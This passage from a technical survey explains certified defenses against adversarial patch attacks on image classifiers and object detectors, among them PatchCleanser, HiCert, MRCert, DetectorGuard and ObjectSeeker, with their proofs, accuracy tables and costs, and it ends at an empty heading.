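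Suppose a patch on a photograph of a truck makes the classifier answer "bus". In one of the 36 masked copies, the mask hides the whole patch, and the classifier answers "truck". In another, the mask hides only part of the patch, and the classifier answers "ship". The other 34 copies get "bus", so a majority vote would be wrong. In the second round, the defense applies the 36 masks again to the "truck" and "ship" copies. The patch is already hidden in the "truck" copy, so a second mask does not change the label. All 36 results agree, and the defense returns "truck". In the "ship" copy, part of the patch is still visible. When one of the second masks hides it, the label changes to "truck", so the results disagree and the defense discards "ship".

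The proof needs one condition, which the PatchCleanser paper calls two-mask correctness. The classifier must give the true label to the clean image under every pair of masks. A pair can use the same mask twice, so the condition also covers images with a single mask. With 36 masks, there are 666 masked images to check: 36 with a single mask and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with two different masks.

Assume the condition holds for a clean photograph of a truck, and let M be a mask that hides the attacker's patch. Once M is on, the attacked photograph and the clean one are identical, so every copy that includes M gets the label "truck" whatever the patch contains. The defense can return a label in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

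- If the first round is unanimous, the copy under M is among those that agree, so the agreed label is "truck".
- If a wrong minority label appears under some other mask N, the second round includes the copy with both N and M. That copy gets the label "truck", the copies disagree, and the defense discards N.
- If the most common label in the first round is wrong, "truck" is a minority label under M. Every second-round copy for M includes M, so they all get the label "truck", and the defense returns it before it can fall back on the majority.

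The evaluator therefore checks 666 copies of a clean, labelled image without simulating an attack. The check can fail even if no attack would succeed, because two 64-pixel masks may together hide a small object that a 32-pixel patch could not.

A clean image usually needs only the 36 runs of the first round, because the copies agree. Each minority label adds up to 35 new copies, for a worst case of 666 runs. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant with a much lower worst case. It applies two masks that gave different labels at once and discards the one whose label does not match the combined copy's. If two-mask correctness holds, a mask that hides the patch is never discarded, so the certificate is the same. Each comparison eliminates a mask, so 36 masks need at most 71 runs. Clean accuracy is slightly lower because, on an image that fails the check, a wrong minority label can be chosen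 through single comparisons, without having to survive a whole second round.

### Accuracy by patch size

The table gives PatchCleanser's results on ImageNet, in per cent, with a vision transformer and 36 masks. Without a defense, the same transformer labels 84.8% of clean images correctly.

| Patch, share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1 | 66.4 |
| 2% (32×32) | 83.9 | 62.1 |
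| 3% | 83.8 | 59.0 |
| 8% (64×64) | above 80 | 46.1 |
| 25% (112×112) | above 80 | 20.5 |

The defense lowers clean accuracy by about one point at the usual patch sizes. Against the 2% patch, Salman and colleagues' best voting defense certified only 38.3% of images. Its undefended network was about three points less accurate, which explains only a small part of the gap.

The figure for the 112×112 patch is surprisingly high. With six mask positions per axis, each mask must be 130 pixels wide, and two masks in opposite corners blank 65% of the picture. The classifier still gets every two-mask copy right for a fifth of the images, partly because the object in an ImageNet photograph often fills much of the frame. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy generally rises with the size of the object, and that a 32×32 patch can completely cover some of the small ones. Certified accuracy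 also varies by class, from 100% for hamsters and African hunting dogs to 4% for "screen" and for one breed of mountain dog. At a patch size of 192×192 pixels, even clean accuracy falls to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

The defense depends on the classifier recognizing partly masked images, which training can improve. Xiang and colleagues blanked two random 128×128 squares in each training image, a standard technique called Cutout. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, this raised certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0% for a ResNet, but only from 59.4% to 62.1% for the vision transformer, which already tolerated missing regions. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the ResNet went from 0.9% to 65.3% against a 2.4% patch. Masking part of a digit can easily make it look like another, so a network trained without masked images is unlikely to classify it correctly.

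Long, thin patches need masks of other shapes. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, or 502 pixels, Xiang and colleagues used six rectangles: 5×224, 12×83, 23×38, 39×20, 84×12 and 224×5. For example, a patch 10 pixels high can be at most 50 wide, so it fits inside the 12×83 rectangle. Masks built for all six shapes certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet images, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could use only a 1% square. That reduction is reasonable if the defender doesn't know the patch's shape in advance.

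### When the patch is larger than expected

A mask set with mask width m and stride s is guaranteed to cover any patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide, but not a wider one. For example, none of the masks for a 32-pixel patch fully covers a 33-pixel patch spanning columns 32 to 64. The first mask ends at column 63 and the second begins at column 33, so each leaves one column of the patch exposed. The same happens to 33-pixel patches starting at columns 65, 98 and 131, and an attacker who knows the mask layout can place a patch at any of these positions.

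One exposed column may be too little to change a label, but the proof no longer applies, and the gaps in coverage grow quickly with patch size. No mask fully covers a 48×48 patch at about two-thirds of its possible positions. If the patch is more than 64 pixels wide, no mask fully covers it at any position, so every copy in the first round still contains some of the patch.

Overestimating the patch size is the safe choice. The check depends only on the masks, so a defender who prepares for a 64×64 patch certifies 46.1% of ImageNet images against that patch and every smaller one. Clean accuracy hardly changes. A 64×64 patch has four times the area of a 2% patch, but PatchCleanser's 46.1% is still well above PatchGuard's 26.0%.

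### Reducing the computation

PatchCleanser is slow. On one graphics card, processing images one at a time, the undefended vision transformer took 16.7 milliseconds per image. The defended one took 672 milliseconds with 36 masks, about 40 times as long. Using four masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy against the 2% patch fell to 44.3%.

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation that double-masking requires by moving the masks inside the network. It splits the classifier in two. The first part has small receptive fields, as in PatchGuard, and runs once. Double-masking then blanks blocks of features instead of pixels, so only the second part, which can combine information from the whole image, has to run again for each mask.

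The defender chooses where to split the network. If the first part is empty, the masks apply directly to the image and the result is PatchCleanser. If the first part contains nearly all the layers, only a weighted sum and a final classification step remain, and repeating those takes very little compute. But then more of the network works from small regions, which lowers accuracy. According to Xiang and colleagues, the fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended transformer and certify at least 18 percentage points more ImageNet images against a 2% patch than earlier defenses of similar speed. When Zhou and colleagues later reran PatchCURE with the split halfway through the transformer's twelve layers, it reached 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a 32×32 patch.

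*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops the second round of masking. It places the masks so that at least k of them, usually 6, hide any given patch. If the masked copies disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defense returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. Lyu, Lin and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, 13 points more than PatchCleanser, and say that computation grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square.

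Neither advantage holds up well. The theorems in *CertMask* establish how many masks hide the patch, but not that the returned label is correct. Suppose the classifier predicts "truck" under the six masks that hide the patch and under a seventh that hides most of it, but "bus" under all the others. "Truck" then appears seven times instead of six, so the rule returns the majority label, "bus". This can happen even if the classifier labels the patch-free image correctly under each single mask. The reported 75.5% is close to what one round of masks can certify for attack detection, and without a proof that the label is correct, it should not count as certified recovery.

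The saving in computation depends on the number of masks, which is large. For a mask of width M and a patch of width p, the patch's centre can lie anywhere in an interval of length M − p and the mask will still hide it. The defense lays these intervals end to end, three deep along one axis and two deep along the other to get k = 6. With L for the width of the image, the number of masks is

⌈3L / (M − p)⌉ × ⌈2L / (M − p)⌉

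For the 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues used masks 48 pixels wide. M − p is then 16, and the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser needs 36 runs for a typical clean image and at most 666 for any image. Lyu and colleagues do not report running times. The smaller masks leave more of the image visible, which probably explains part of the higher score.

### Several labels for one image

A street scene may contain a truck, a pedestrian and a traffic light, so a classifier for such scenes predicts whether each label applies. *PatchDEMUX* treats each label as a separate binary classification and applies an existing certified defense to it. When that defense is PatchCleanser, the extra labels add almost no computation, because one run of the network on a masked copy of the image scores all of them.

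The certificates then give lower bounds on precision and recall. Suppose an image contains a truck, a person and a dog, and the defense certifies "yes" for only the truck and the person. The evaluator assumes the attacker can hide the dog, so certified recall is 2/3. If the defense also fails to certify "no" for two absent labels, the evaluator counts both as false alarms, and certified precision is 2/4. These bounds are pessimistic because they assume the attacker can succeed on every uncertified label at once. A single patch can be in only one place, and the position that hides the dog may not be the one that makes the defense falsely report a bus. *PatchDEMUX* uses this fact in a second certification procedure that tightens the bounds.

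On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects, the undefended classifier has an average precision of 91.1%. With the defense and no attack, this falls to 85.3%, and the certified average precision is 44.9%. On the smaller PASCAL VOC collection, the three figures are 96.1%, 92.6% and 56.0%. These figures measure only how well the classifier identifies which kinds of objects are in an image, not how well it locates them.

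### Alerts instead of recovery

The first round of masks is enough for certified attack detection. The defense labels the unmasked image and each masked copy, and raises an alert if any of the labels differ. Suppose the classifier labels every singly masked copy of the clean image correctly. If a patch then causes a wrong label, the mask that covers the patch restores the correct one, and the mismatch triggers the alert. The check needs 36 masked copies instead of 666, and the classifier only has to label images with one masked region.

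An early defense of this kind, Minority Reports, masked the pixels at every position and was too slow for ImageNet. PatchGuard++, by Xiang and colleagues, instead runs a BagNet once and moves the mask over its feature grid. To reduce false alerts, it ignores a disagreeing masked copy if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. This makes certification harder, because the classifier must label every masked copy correctly and with confidence above the threshold. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy from 28.0% to 39.0% and reduced clean accuracy from 62.9% to 60.9%.

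PatchCensor, by Huang and colleagues, applies the one-round test to vision transformers, which raises both figures considerably. The paper's main table originally mixed two metrics under one name, and the corrected certified accuracy for a 2% patch on ImageNet is 69.4%. CrossCert compares the outputs of different recovery defenses and certifies 64.8% on the same test. For some images, it also offers a stronger certificate that guarantees the right label with no alert, so an attacker cannot use a patch just to set off alarms.

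False alerts make these percentages look better than they are. Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with Minority Reports on ImageNet with a 2% patch, using the same transformer and masks for both. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images, but only at settings that also raised alerts on many clean ones. At settings that kept its clean accuracy near 84%, it certified about 60%, roughly the same as PatchCleanser, which always returns a label rather than an alert.

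### Images the classifier already gets wrong

The one-round test cannot protect an image that the classifier mislabels before any attack. PatchCensor guarantees an alert only when a patch changes the label. If the classifier already labels a warning sign "no speed limit", the attacker only has to keep it from labeling any masked copy differently. PatchGuard++ checks for wrong labels rather than changed ones, but it requires the classifier to label every masked copy correctly. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* found only one image that met this condition among 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images.

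HiCert, the defense in that paper, tolerates wrong labels among the masked copies as long as the classifier has low confidence in them. The operator sets a confidence threshold, say 0.8. HiCert certifies a clean image if every masked copy with a wrong label has confidence below 0.8. In use, it raises an alert if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image, or gets the same label with confidence below 0.8.

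The proof again relies on the mask that hides the patch. Under that mask, the model gives the attacked image and the clean one the same label with the same confidence. If that label is right, it differs from the wrong label the attacker produced, so HiCert raises an alert. If the label under the mask is wrong, its confidence is below 0.8. HiCert then raises an alert either because the label differs from the attacker's or because it matches with low confidence.

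With a 32×32 patch on ImageNet, HiCert at a threshold of 0.8 certified 82.0% of images, while the underlying classifier labelled 82.5% correctly. The plain one-round test certified 69.3%. HiCert also certified about two-thirds of the misclassified images. But it raised false alerts on 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier labelled correctly, compared with 16.0% for the plain test. As a result, only 42.4% of clean images received the right label and no alert, compared with 69.3% for the plain test. At a threshold of 1, HiCert would certify every image but also raise an alert on each one, so certified accuracy alone is a poor guide to its usefulness. HiCert may suit a checkpoint where a person follows up on alerts. The plain test is better for a camera that has to act on most frames, although it also raises alerts often.

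### The defenses side by side

All figures in the table are for ImageNet with one square patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracies are percentages. A run is one pass of a whole image through the network. The times in milliseconds all come from the PatchCleanser experiments and are not comparable with times in other papers. For example, PatchGuard took 44 milliseconds in those experiments but 16.6 in the PatchGuard paper.

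| Defense | Certificate | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard with BagNet | Right label | 54.6 | 26.0 | 1 run, 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | Right label | 83.9 | 62.1 | 36 runs or more, 672 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 4 masks | Right label | 82.7 | 44.3 | 4 runs or more, 79 ms |
| PatchCURE, split halfway | Right label | 81.4 | 53.4 | First half once, second half for each mask |
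| CertMask | Not proved for the label | 84.5 | 75.5 | 1,176 runs |
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | Right label or alert | 60.9 | 39.0 | 1 run, then final steps for each mask |
| PatchCensor | Right label or alert | 81.8 | 69.4 | 1 run for each mask |
| CrossCert | Right label or alert | 81.7 | 64.8 | Several recovery defenses |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | Right label or alert | 82.5 | 82.0 | 1 run for each mask, plus 1 |

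Clean accuracy for HiCert counts a right label even if an alert accompanies it, whereas for PatchGuard++ a false alert lowers the figure.

### Certifying a live input

The certified accuracies in the table are all percentages over clean, labelled test images. An operator cannot determine from them whether to trust the answer for one live photograph, which may already contain a patch. The operator needs to know this, for instance, before a vehicle acts on the answer without a human check.

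The absence of an alert does not guarantee that the label is correct either. If an image is certified, any attacked version of it that gets a wrong label triggers an alert. But the live photograph may be an attacked version of an image that was never certifiable, in which case a wrong label can pass without an alert.

In principle, a recovery certificate for a live photograph can also cover the clean photograph an attacker started from. If the attacker added only one patch, the two photographs differ only inside that patch, so the clean one is among the images that one patch could make from the live one. A defense that provably gives the same answer for all those images therefore gives it for the clean photograph too. Zhou and colleagues take this argument from earlier work on image segmentation. Voting defenses can use it directly, by counting votes on the live photograph and checking whether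 the lead is large enough. PatchCleanser's check cannot, because it requires unanimity, which a successful patch breaks.

MRCert first checks whether the label stays the same under every pair of masks. If it does, MRCert treats the photograph as clean, and it issues a certificate if the label also survives every set of three masks. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask that may have removed a patch. It keeps that mask in place and returns the resulting label if the label survives every pair of additional masks. To issue a certificate in this case, MRCert requires the label to survive every set of three additional masks.

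The extra masks are necessary because certifying a patched photograph means showing that one more patch-sized change, anywhere in it, would leave the label the same. Some of the changed photographs then differ from the clean original by two patches. Two masks have to hide those patches, and two more have to confirm that the label is stable.

An evaluator can also work out from a clean test image whether MRCert would certify every patched version of that image it might receive. It would if the classifier is right under every set of four masks, which is also the condition for a PatchCleanser-style defense against two patches. Zhou and colleagues call the share of images that meet this condition "round-trip certified accuracy". The table gives their results on clean ImageNet images, in per cent. The voting defense comes from *CrossCert*, and PatchCURE uses the halfway split.

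| Defense | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16×16 (0.5%) | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| PatchCURE | 16×16 (0.5%) | 81.6 | 63.5 | Impossible |
| MRCert | 16×16 (0.5%) | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| Voting | 32×32 (2%) | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| PatchCURE | 32×32 (2%) | 81.4 | 53.4 | Impossible |
| MRCert | 32×32 (2%) | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

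For the 2% patch, the guarantee that an attacked photograph will get both the right label and a certificate holds for fewer than one image in six. Much of the loss comes from using four masks, which remove far more of the picture than two. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, about 2.4 seconds each. Zhou and colleagues give 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser on the same job. MRCert examines many more combinations of masks than PatchCleanser, but it applies them to features, as PatchCURE does.

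Accuracy under an actual attack was somewhat higher than the guarantee. When Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32×32 patches, the undefended classifier got none of them right. MRCert recovered the right label for 49.0% of the images and certified it for 24.8%. PatchCURE recovered the right label for 62.2% but could not certify any of them. PatchCURE is therefore the better choice for an operator who only needs the most right answers. MRCert makes sense if the system acts differently when it has a certificate, such as by proceeding without a human check.

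Even then, the certificate guarantees only that the patch did not change the answer. If the classifier would misclassify the clean photograph, MRCert can certify that wrong answer. The voting defense is more prone to this error because its clean accuracy is about ten points lower.

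## DetectorGuard: the first certificate for an object detector

PatchGuard and PatchCleanser protect a single label for the whole image, but an object detector outputs many boxes, and an attacker can hide a truck by removing just one of them. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first object detector with a certificate against such hiding attacks. It uses an ordinary detector to predict the boxes and a PatchGuard-type classifier only to check for missed objects.

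### Why a robust classifier is not yet a robust detector

A simpler design would slide a robust classifier over the image, label each window as some object or as background, and merge the labels into boxes. The classifier's certificate would cover only the label of a single window. An object spans many windows, so a patch that changes a few labels could shrink the object's box, shift it or split it in two, even if most windows are still labeled correctly.

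Errors also multiply because PatchGuard-type classifiers already make many mistakes on clean images, and a detector needs a correct answer at every location. In DetectorGuard's standard setting, an image has 1,681 overlapping windows. If the classifier mistook background for an object in just 1% of them, about 17 windows per image would be wrong. Neighbouring windows tend to fail together, so these errors might produce only two or three false objects per image, but nearly every image would still contain at least one.

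### Mapping where objects seem to be

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, on the whole image and separately runs a BagNet with receptive fields of 33×33 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart. For a 416×416 image, the BagNet produces a 48×48 grid of cells. A 32×32 patch can corrupt at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 cells along each axis, or 64 of the 2,304 cells in the grid.

A window of 8×8 cells then slides over the grid. At each position, the defense sets negative scores to zero and combines the cells' scores for each object class and for background. BagNet runs only once, so classifying all the windows takes little extra time.

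Each window adds its scores to all 64 cells inside it. For each cell, the defense takes the highest total among the object classes and discards the label. It marks the cell if that total exceeds 64 × T, where T is a threshold the designer sets. Most cells lie in 64 windows, so they need an average score above T. The marked and unmarked cells form an objectness map, which shows where objects seem to be but not what they are. Confusing bicycles with motorbikes does no harm here, because either label produces a mark.

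### Comparing the boxes with the map

For each box from the ordinary detector, DetectorGuard erases all the map's marks inside it, because the detected object accounts for them. It then looks for clusters among the remaining marks. A cluster needs at least one cell with 24 or more marked cells among the 29 within a distance of three, including itself, so a few scattered marks are not enough.

There are three possible outcomes for an object or a patch of background:

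- **The box and the map agree.** The detector draws a box around a truck, and the map has marks there. The defense keeps the box.
- **The map has a cluster that no box explains.** The defense raises an alert and outputs no boxes for the image.
- **A box has no marks inside it.** The defense keeps the box anyway.

DetectorGuard preserves clean performance by keeping boxes even where the robust classifier has marked no object. The classifier often misses objects, so requiring its marks for every box would remove correct detections. On a clean image, the output is the same as the ordinary detector's unless there is a false alert. Keeping unmarked boxes also lets through boxes that an attacker has invented, so the certificate covers only hiding attacks.

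The classifier's errors on clean images therefore matter only when it marks background as an object. Xiang and Mittal could suppress most of these errors by raising T or requiring denser clusters. Both changes make the map miss more real objects, which does no harm on clean images but reduces the number of objects the defense can certify. Larger windows, like larger receptive fields, improve accuracy but give a patch more influence. With 8×8 windows, a 32×32 patch can affect up to 225 of the 1,681 windows.

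### What the theorem guarantees

The proof assumes nothing about how the ordinary detector behaves under attack. It only has to show that enough of the object stays marked on the map.

The evaluator starts with a clean image and the true box of, say, a truck, and checks that DetectorGuard detects the truck. For each patch position, the evaluator sets the scores of all cells within the patch's reach to zero and recomputes the map. As in PatchGuard, no patch at that position can lower the scores further, so the map under a real attack contains every mark in this worst-case map. If the marks inside the truck's box still form a cluster at every patch position, the evaluator certifies the truck.

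Suppose an attacker places a patch in the scene, and the ordinary detector outputs no box that overlaps the truck's area on the map. Then no box erases the truck's marks, so the cluster remains and the defense raises an alert. For a certified object, DetectorGuard therefore always either raises an alert or outputs a box that covers at least part of the object's area.

The certificate sets no minimum for how much of the object a box must cover and does not guarantee the label. The box may not even belong to the object. If two trucks are parked close together, the box around one may overlap the other and erase enough of the second truck's marks to break up their cluster. The defense then reports one truck instead of two without an alert, and the theorem still holds. A single huge box over the whole image would also satisfy the theorem.

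Xiang and Mittal defend the weak requirement by pointing out that a patch may cover much of an object and leave only part of it recognizable. They also argue that a self-driving car will still stop if it mistakes another car for a pedestrian. For traffic signs, where the label matters, they suggest passing the box to a robust image classifier. The guarantee is less useful for counting the vehicles in a convoy, where one box for two trucks is an error.

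### Certified recall and false alerts

Xiang and Mittal tested DetectorGuard on VOC, COCO and KITTI, a set of street scenes photographed from a car. They used a 32×32-pixel patch, which covers about 0.6% of the image and could be placed anywhere in it. They sorted the patch positions into three groups and certified each object separately against each group. Over-patches lie entirely on the object, close-patches are less than eight grid cells (about 64 pixels) away, and far-patches are farther away.

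Far-patches belong in the test because detectors also use an object's surroundings. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an attack in which one patch can hide every object in a scene without overlapping any of them.

The table gives the original results, in per cent, with YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector. The false-alert rate is the share of clean images that trigger an alert. To measure this rate and certified recall, Xiang and Mittal set the confidence threshold so that the detector found 80% of objects in clean VOC and KITTI images and 60% in COCO images.

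| Images | AP, undefended | AP, defended | False alerts | Certified recall, far | Certified recall, close | Certified recall, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 92.9 | 92.4 | 4.0 | 24.6 | 18.6 | 7.5 |
| COCO | 73.6 | 73.4 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| KITTI | 93.1 | 92.4 | 1.7 | 30.6 | 10.9 | 2.1 |

The defense lowers clean AP by less than one point, even though the calculation treats every object in a falsely alerted image as missed. However, AP understates false alerts because it also covers low confidence thresholds, where the detector outputs more boxes and leaves fewer marks unexplained. An operator who raises the threshold to avoid wrong boxes gets more false alerts.

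Certified recall is low, and a better ordinary detector would hardly raise it. Xiang and Mittal simulated a detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, and certified recall on VOC rose only to 28.6% for far-patches, 20.7% for close-patches and 8.3% for over-patches. The map is the main limit. A far-patch can affect few, if any, of the windows that contain the object, so the map finds only roughly 28.6% of objects even without an attack. Clean AP does not reflect these misses because the defense keeps boxes that the map does not support.

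Small objects account for much of the shortfall. About 15% of VOC objects and 45% of COCO and KITTI objects are smaller than the patch, which can therefore cover them completely. Certified recall is higher for larger objects. For example, Xiang and Mittal certified about 60% of the dogs in VOC against close-patches. Reducing the patch to 8×8 pixels raised certified recall on VOC by only 2.0 points for close-patches and 2.8 points for over-patches.

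DetectorGuard also tests PatchGuard's robust masking in place of setting negative scores to zero. With masking, certified recall against over-patches on VOC fell from 8.3% to 4.7%, because masking gives a looser lower bound on the evidence for an object.

### The re-evaluation with a larger patch

Xiang and colleagues later retested DetectorGuard to compare it with ObjectSeeker, a defense that certifies more objects and raises no alerts. They used a newer detector, YOLOR, and a square patch covering 1% of the image. They also counted patches that only partly overlap the object as over-patches, so the results below, in per cent, are not directly comparable with the original ones.

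| Images | AP, undefended | AP, defended | False alerts | Certified recall, far | Certified recall, close | Certified recall, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 94.3 | 93.0 | 5.2 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| COCO | 70.3 | 69.6 | 2.4 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| KITTI | 93.2 | 93.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

On VOC and COCO, certified recall is higher than in the original test even though the patch is larger. The false-alert rate also rose on these datasets, while on KITTI both certified recall and the false-alert rate fell. This suggests that the map marked cells more readily on VOC and COCO and less readily on KITTI, since extra marks lead to more certificates and more false alerts. The higher recall therefore probably does not mean that the defense works better against large patches.

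### Acting on an alert within seconds

Computing time is not the main obstacle to using DetectorGuard in a vehicle. On VOC images, YOLOv4 took 54.0 milliseconds, the map 48.5 and the comparison 0.2. With two graphics cards working in parallel, the defense is about as fast as the undefended detector, and with one card it takes about twice as long.

An alert, however, carries very little information. It replaces all the boxes, including correct ones for objects far from the patch, so a driver or control system learns only that something may be somewhere in view. Xiang and colleagues point out that a defense could achieve the same certified recall by replacing the alert with boxes of every class covering the whole image, because those boxes would overlap every object. DetectorGuard locates the unexplained cluster, and showing its position to the operator would make the alert more useful, but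 the published algorithm returns only the alert.

Xiang and Mittal suggest that a self-driving car could respond to an alert by handing control back to the driver. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres for every second the driver needs to understand the situation. The driver would also face frequent false alerts. With a false-alert rate of 1.7% of images and ten images a second, one would occur every six seconds on average. Successive images look alike, so false alerts would probably come in bursts, but a driver would still soon learn to ignore the alerts. If one image in 10,000 showed a real attack, there would be about 170 false alerts for every real one.

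Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* that an attacker can also force constant alerts. If a car brakes at every alert, a roadside patch may be enough to stop it.

Even without an alert, the road may not be clear. In the original KITTI test, about 98% of objects had no certificate against over-patches, so a patch might hide any of them without triggering an alert. A moving vehicle needs an automatic response to alerts that is safe even if the alert is false, such as slowing down while a second sensor checks the road.

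## ObjectSeeker: detecting objects in half-masked images

DetectorGuard certifies few objects because its objectness map misses most of them, and under attack it may output only an alert. ObjectSeeker, by Xiang and colleagues, drops the map and uses only an ordinary detector. It runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with one side blanked, and combines the resulting boxes. For a certified object it always outputs a box with the right label, and it never raises alerts. The US Army Research Laboratory's AI institute partly funded the work, but the experiments used only everyday photographs and street scenes.

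### Blanking one side of the image

ObjectSeeker divides the image with k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal ones, instead of moving a small mask across the image as PatchCleanser does. Each vertical line produces two copies of the image, one with everything to its left blanked and one with everything to its right blanked. Each horizontal line does the same for the areas above and below it. That makes 4k masked copies, or 120 at the default of k = 30.

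For example, a truck fills columns 400 to 699 and rows 250 to 399 of an image 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high. An attacker has put a patch 77 pixels square, or 1% of the image, in the middle of the truck. The vertical lines are 33 pixels apart. The first line to the right of the patch is at column 594, and blanking everything to the left of that line removes the patch but leaves the last 106 columns of the truck. The first line to the left of the patch is at column 495, and blanking everything to the right of it leaves the first 95 columns. Horizontal lines are less helpful, because they leave only 30 rows of the truck above the patch or 20 below it. The detector therefore has to recognize the truck from about a third of it, at the front or the rear.

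The task is easier with a far-patch, which is more than a tenth of the image away from the object. The lines are about a thirtieth of the image apart, so some line always runs between the patch and the object, and at least one copy shows the whole object and none of the patch. This copy can differ from one object to another.

### Removing duplicate boxes

On a clean image, most of the 120 copies produce another box around the same truck or part of it. Keeping all these boxes would leave few objects undetected, but nearly all of them would be duplicates, so precision would be very low. ObjectSeeker has to remove the duplicates without giving the attacker a way to delete the correct boxes. The attacker can influence every box from the original image and from any copy in which part of the patch is visible.

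The full procedure is:

1. Run the detector on the original image. Its boxes are the base boxes.
2. Run the detector on the 4k masked copies and collect their boxes, called masked boxes.
3. Delete each masked box if a base box with the same label covers more than a share τ of it. The default is τ = 0.6.
4. Group the remaining masked boxes, linking two with the same label if one lies more than 90% inside the other. Replace each group with a single box that covers all its members.
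5. Output the base boxes and the merged boxes.

The third step uses IoA, but with the masked box's area as the denominator. A box around the rear third of a truck has an IoU of at most about 0.33 with a box around the whole truck, so an IoU test would not count it as a duplicate. The IoA test deletes it because the whole-truck box covers nearly all of it. On a clean image, the output is therefore usually just the ordinary detector's boxes. When a patch hides the truck from the detector, no base box covers the masked boxes, so the third step keeps them and the fourth merges them.

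Masked boxes also have to pass a higher confidence threshold than base boxes. If γ is the threshold for base boxes, the one for masked boxes is

max(α, γ + β(1 − γ))

where α and β are constants that the designer chooses for each detector and dataset. For VOC photographs and the detector YOLOR, both are 0.8, so an operator who accepts base boxes above 0.5 accepts masked boxes only above 0.9. Lower thresholds would certify more objects but let through more wrong boxes. ObjectSeeker needs no training beyond that of the detector itself.

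### The certificate and its proof

The evaluator starts with a clean image and an object's true box. For each patch position in the threat model, the evaluator looks through the masked copies that hide the entire patch and searches for a box with the right label that satisfies

(τ × |m| − |m outside g|) / |g| > T

Here |m| is the area of the masked box, |m outside g| is the part of that area outside the true box g, and |g| is the area of g. T is the share of the object that the final output must cover. If the search succeeds at every patch position, the object has a certificate.

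Take the copy that shows the rear third of the truck, and suppose the detector draws a box 100 pixels wide and 160 high. Ten of its rows extend beyond the truck. The masked box has an area of 16,000 pixels, 1,000 of them outside the true box, and the true box has an area of 45,000. The left side of the condition is

(0.6 × 16,000 − 1,000) / 45,000 = 0.19

so the certificate holds for any T below 0.19. To see why, follow this box through the algorithm while the attacker tries to get rid of it.

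The patch is completely hidden in that copy, so the detector produces the box whatever the patch contains. The attacker can only interfere later, during pruning.

Suppose first that no base box deletes this box. The merging step then either keeps it or replaces it with a larger one, so the final box covers at least the same 15,000 pixels, a third of the truck.

If a base box does delete the masked box, it has the label "truck" and covers more than 60% of the masked box, or more than 9,600 pixels. At most 1,000 of these can lie outside the truck, so the base box covers more than 8,600 pixels, or 19%, of the truck. ObjectSeeker outputs every base box, so it outputs this one whether the box is genuine or the attacker created it to delete the masked box.

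In both cases the output contains a "truck" box that covers more than 19% of the truck. Replacing the numbers with symbols gives the general proof. A base box that deletes m covers more than τ × |m| of it. At most |m outside g| of that overlap lies outside the object, so more than τ × |m| − |m outside g| lies inside. Dividing this bound by |g| gives the left side of the condition. If m survives, it covers (|m| − |m outside g|) / |g| of the object, which is at least as much because τ is at most 1.

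The condition also limits the coverage that any certificate can guarantee. If the masked box matches the true box exactly, the left side equals τ, and any deviation lowers it. At the default τ of 0.6, ObjectSeeker can therefore never guarantee that a box covers more than 60% of an object. A higher τ would raise this limit, but more duplicate boxes would remain and average precision would fall.

### Patch size matters only for the evaluation

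The masked copies depend only on the image size and k. Unlike PatchCleanser's operator, ObjectSeeker's does not have to choose a maximum patch size in advance. Any patch that lies entirely on one side of a line disappears from one of that line's two copies, whether it is a small square or a strip the full height of the image.

The evaluator needs to know the patch size, because the certificate requires a check at every position the patch could occupy, and the size determines which masked copies hide the patch. Any evaluation would need this information, since a patch of unlimited size could cover the whole object. But the detector only has to process the 120 masked copies of the clean image once. The same boxes can be reused for every patch size, shape and position, and only the geometric check has to be repeated.

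Xiang and colleagues tested one fixed setup against many threat models. As the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall on VOC hardly changed for far-patches and close-patches. A mask that hides the patch already blanks everything on that side of the line, so extending the patch away from the object doesn't help the attacker. For over-patches, certified recall fell steadily because a larger patch hides more of the object.

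Patch shape made little difference to ObjectSeeker's certified recall against over-patches, which stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% for 1% patches with proportions from 16:1 to 1:16. So a long panel on the side of a truck is about as hard to certify against as a square of equal area. PatchGuard achieved something similar, but only when the defender matched its window to the panel's proportions.

### Certified recall against a 1% patch

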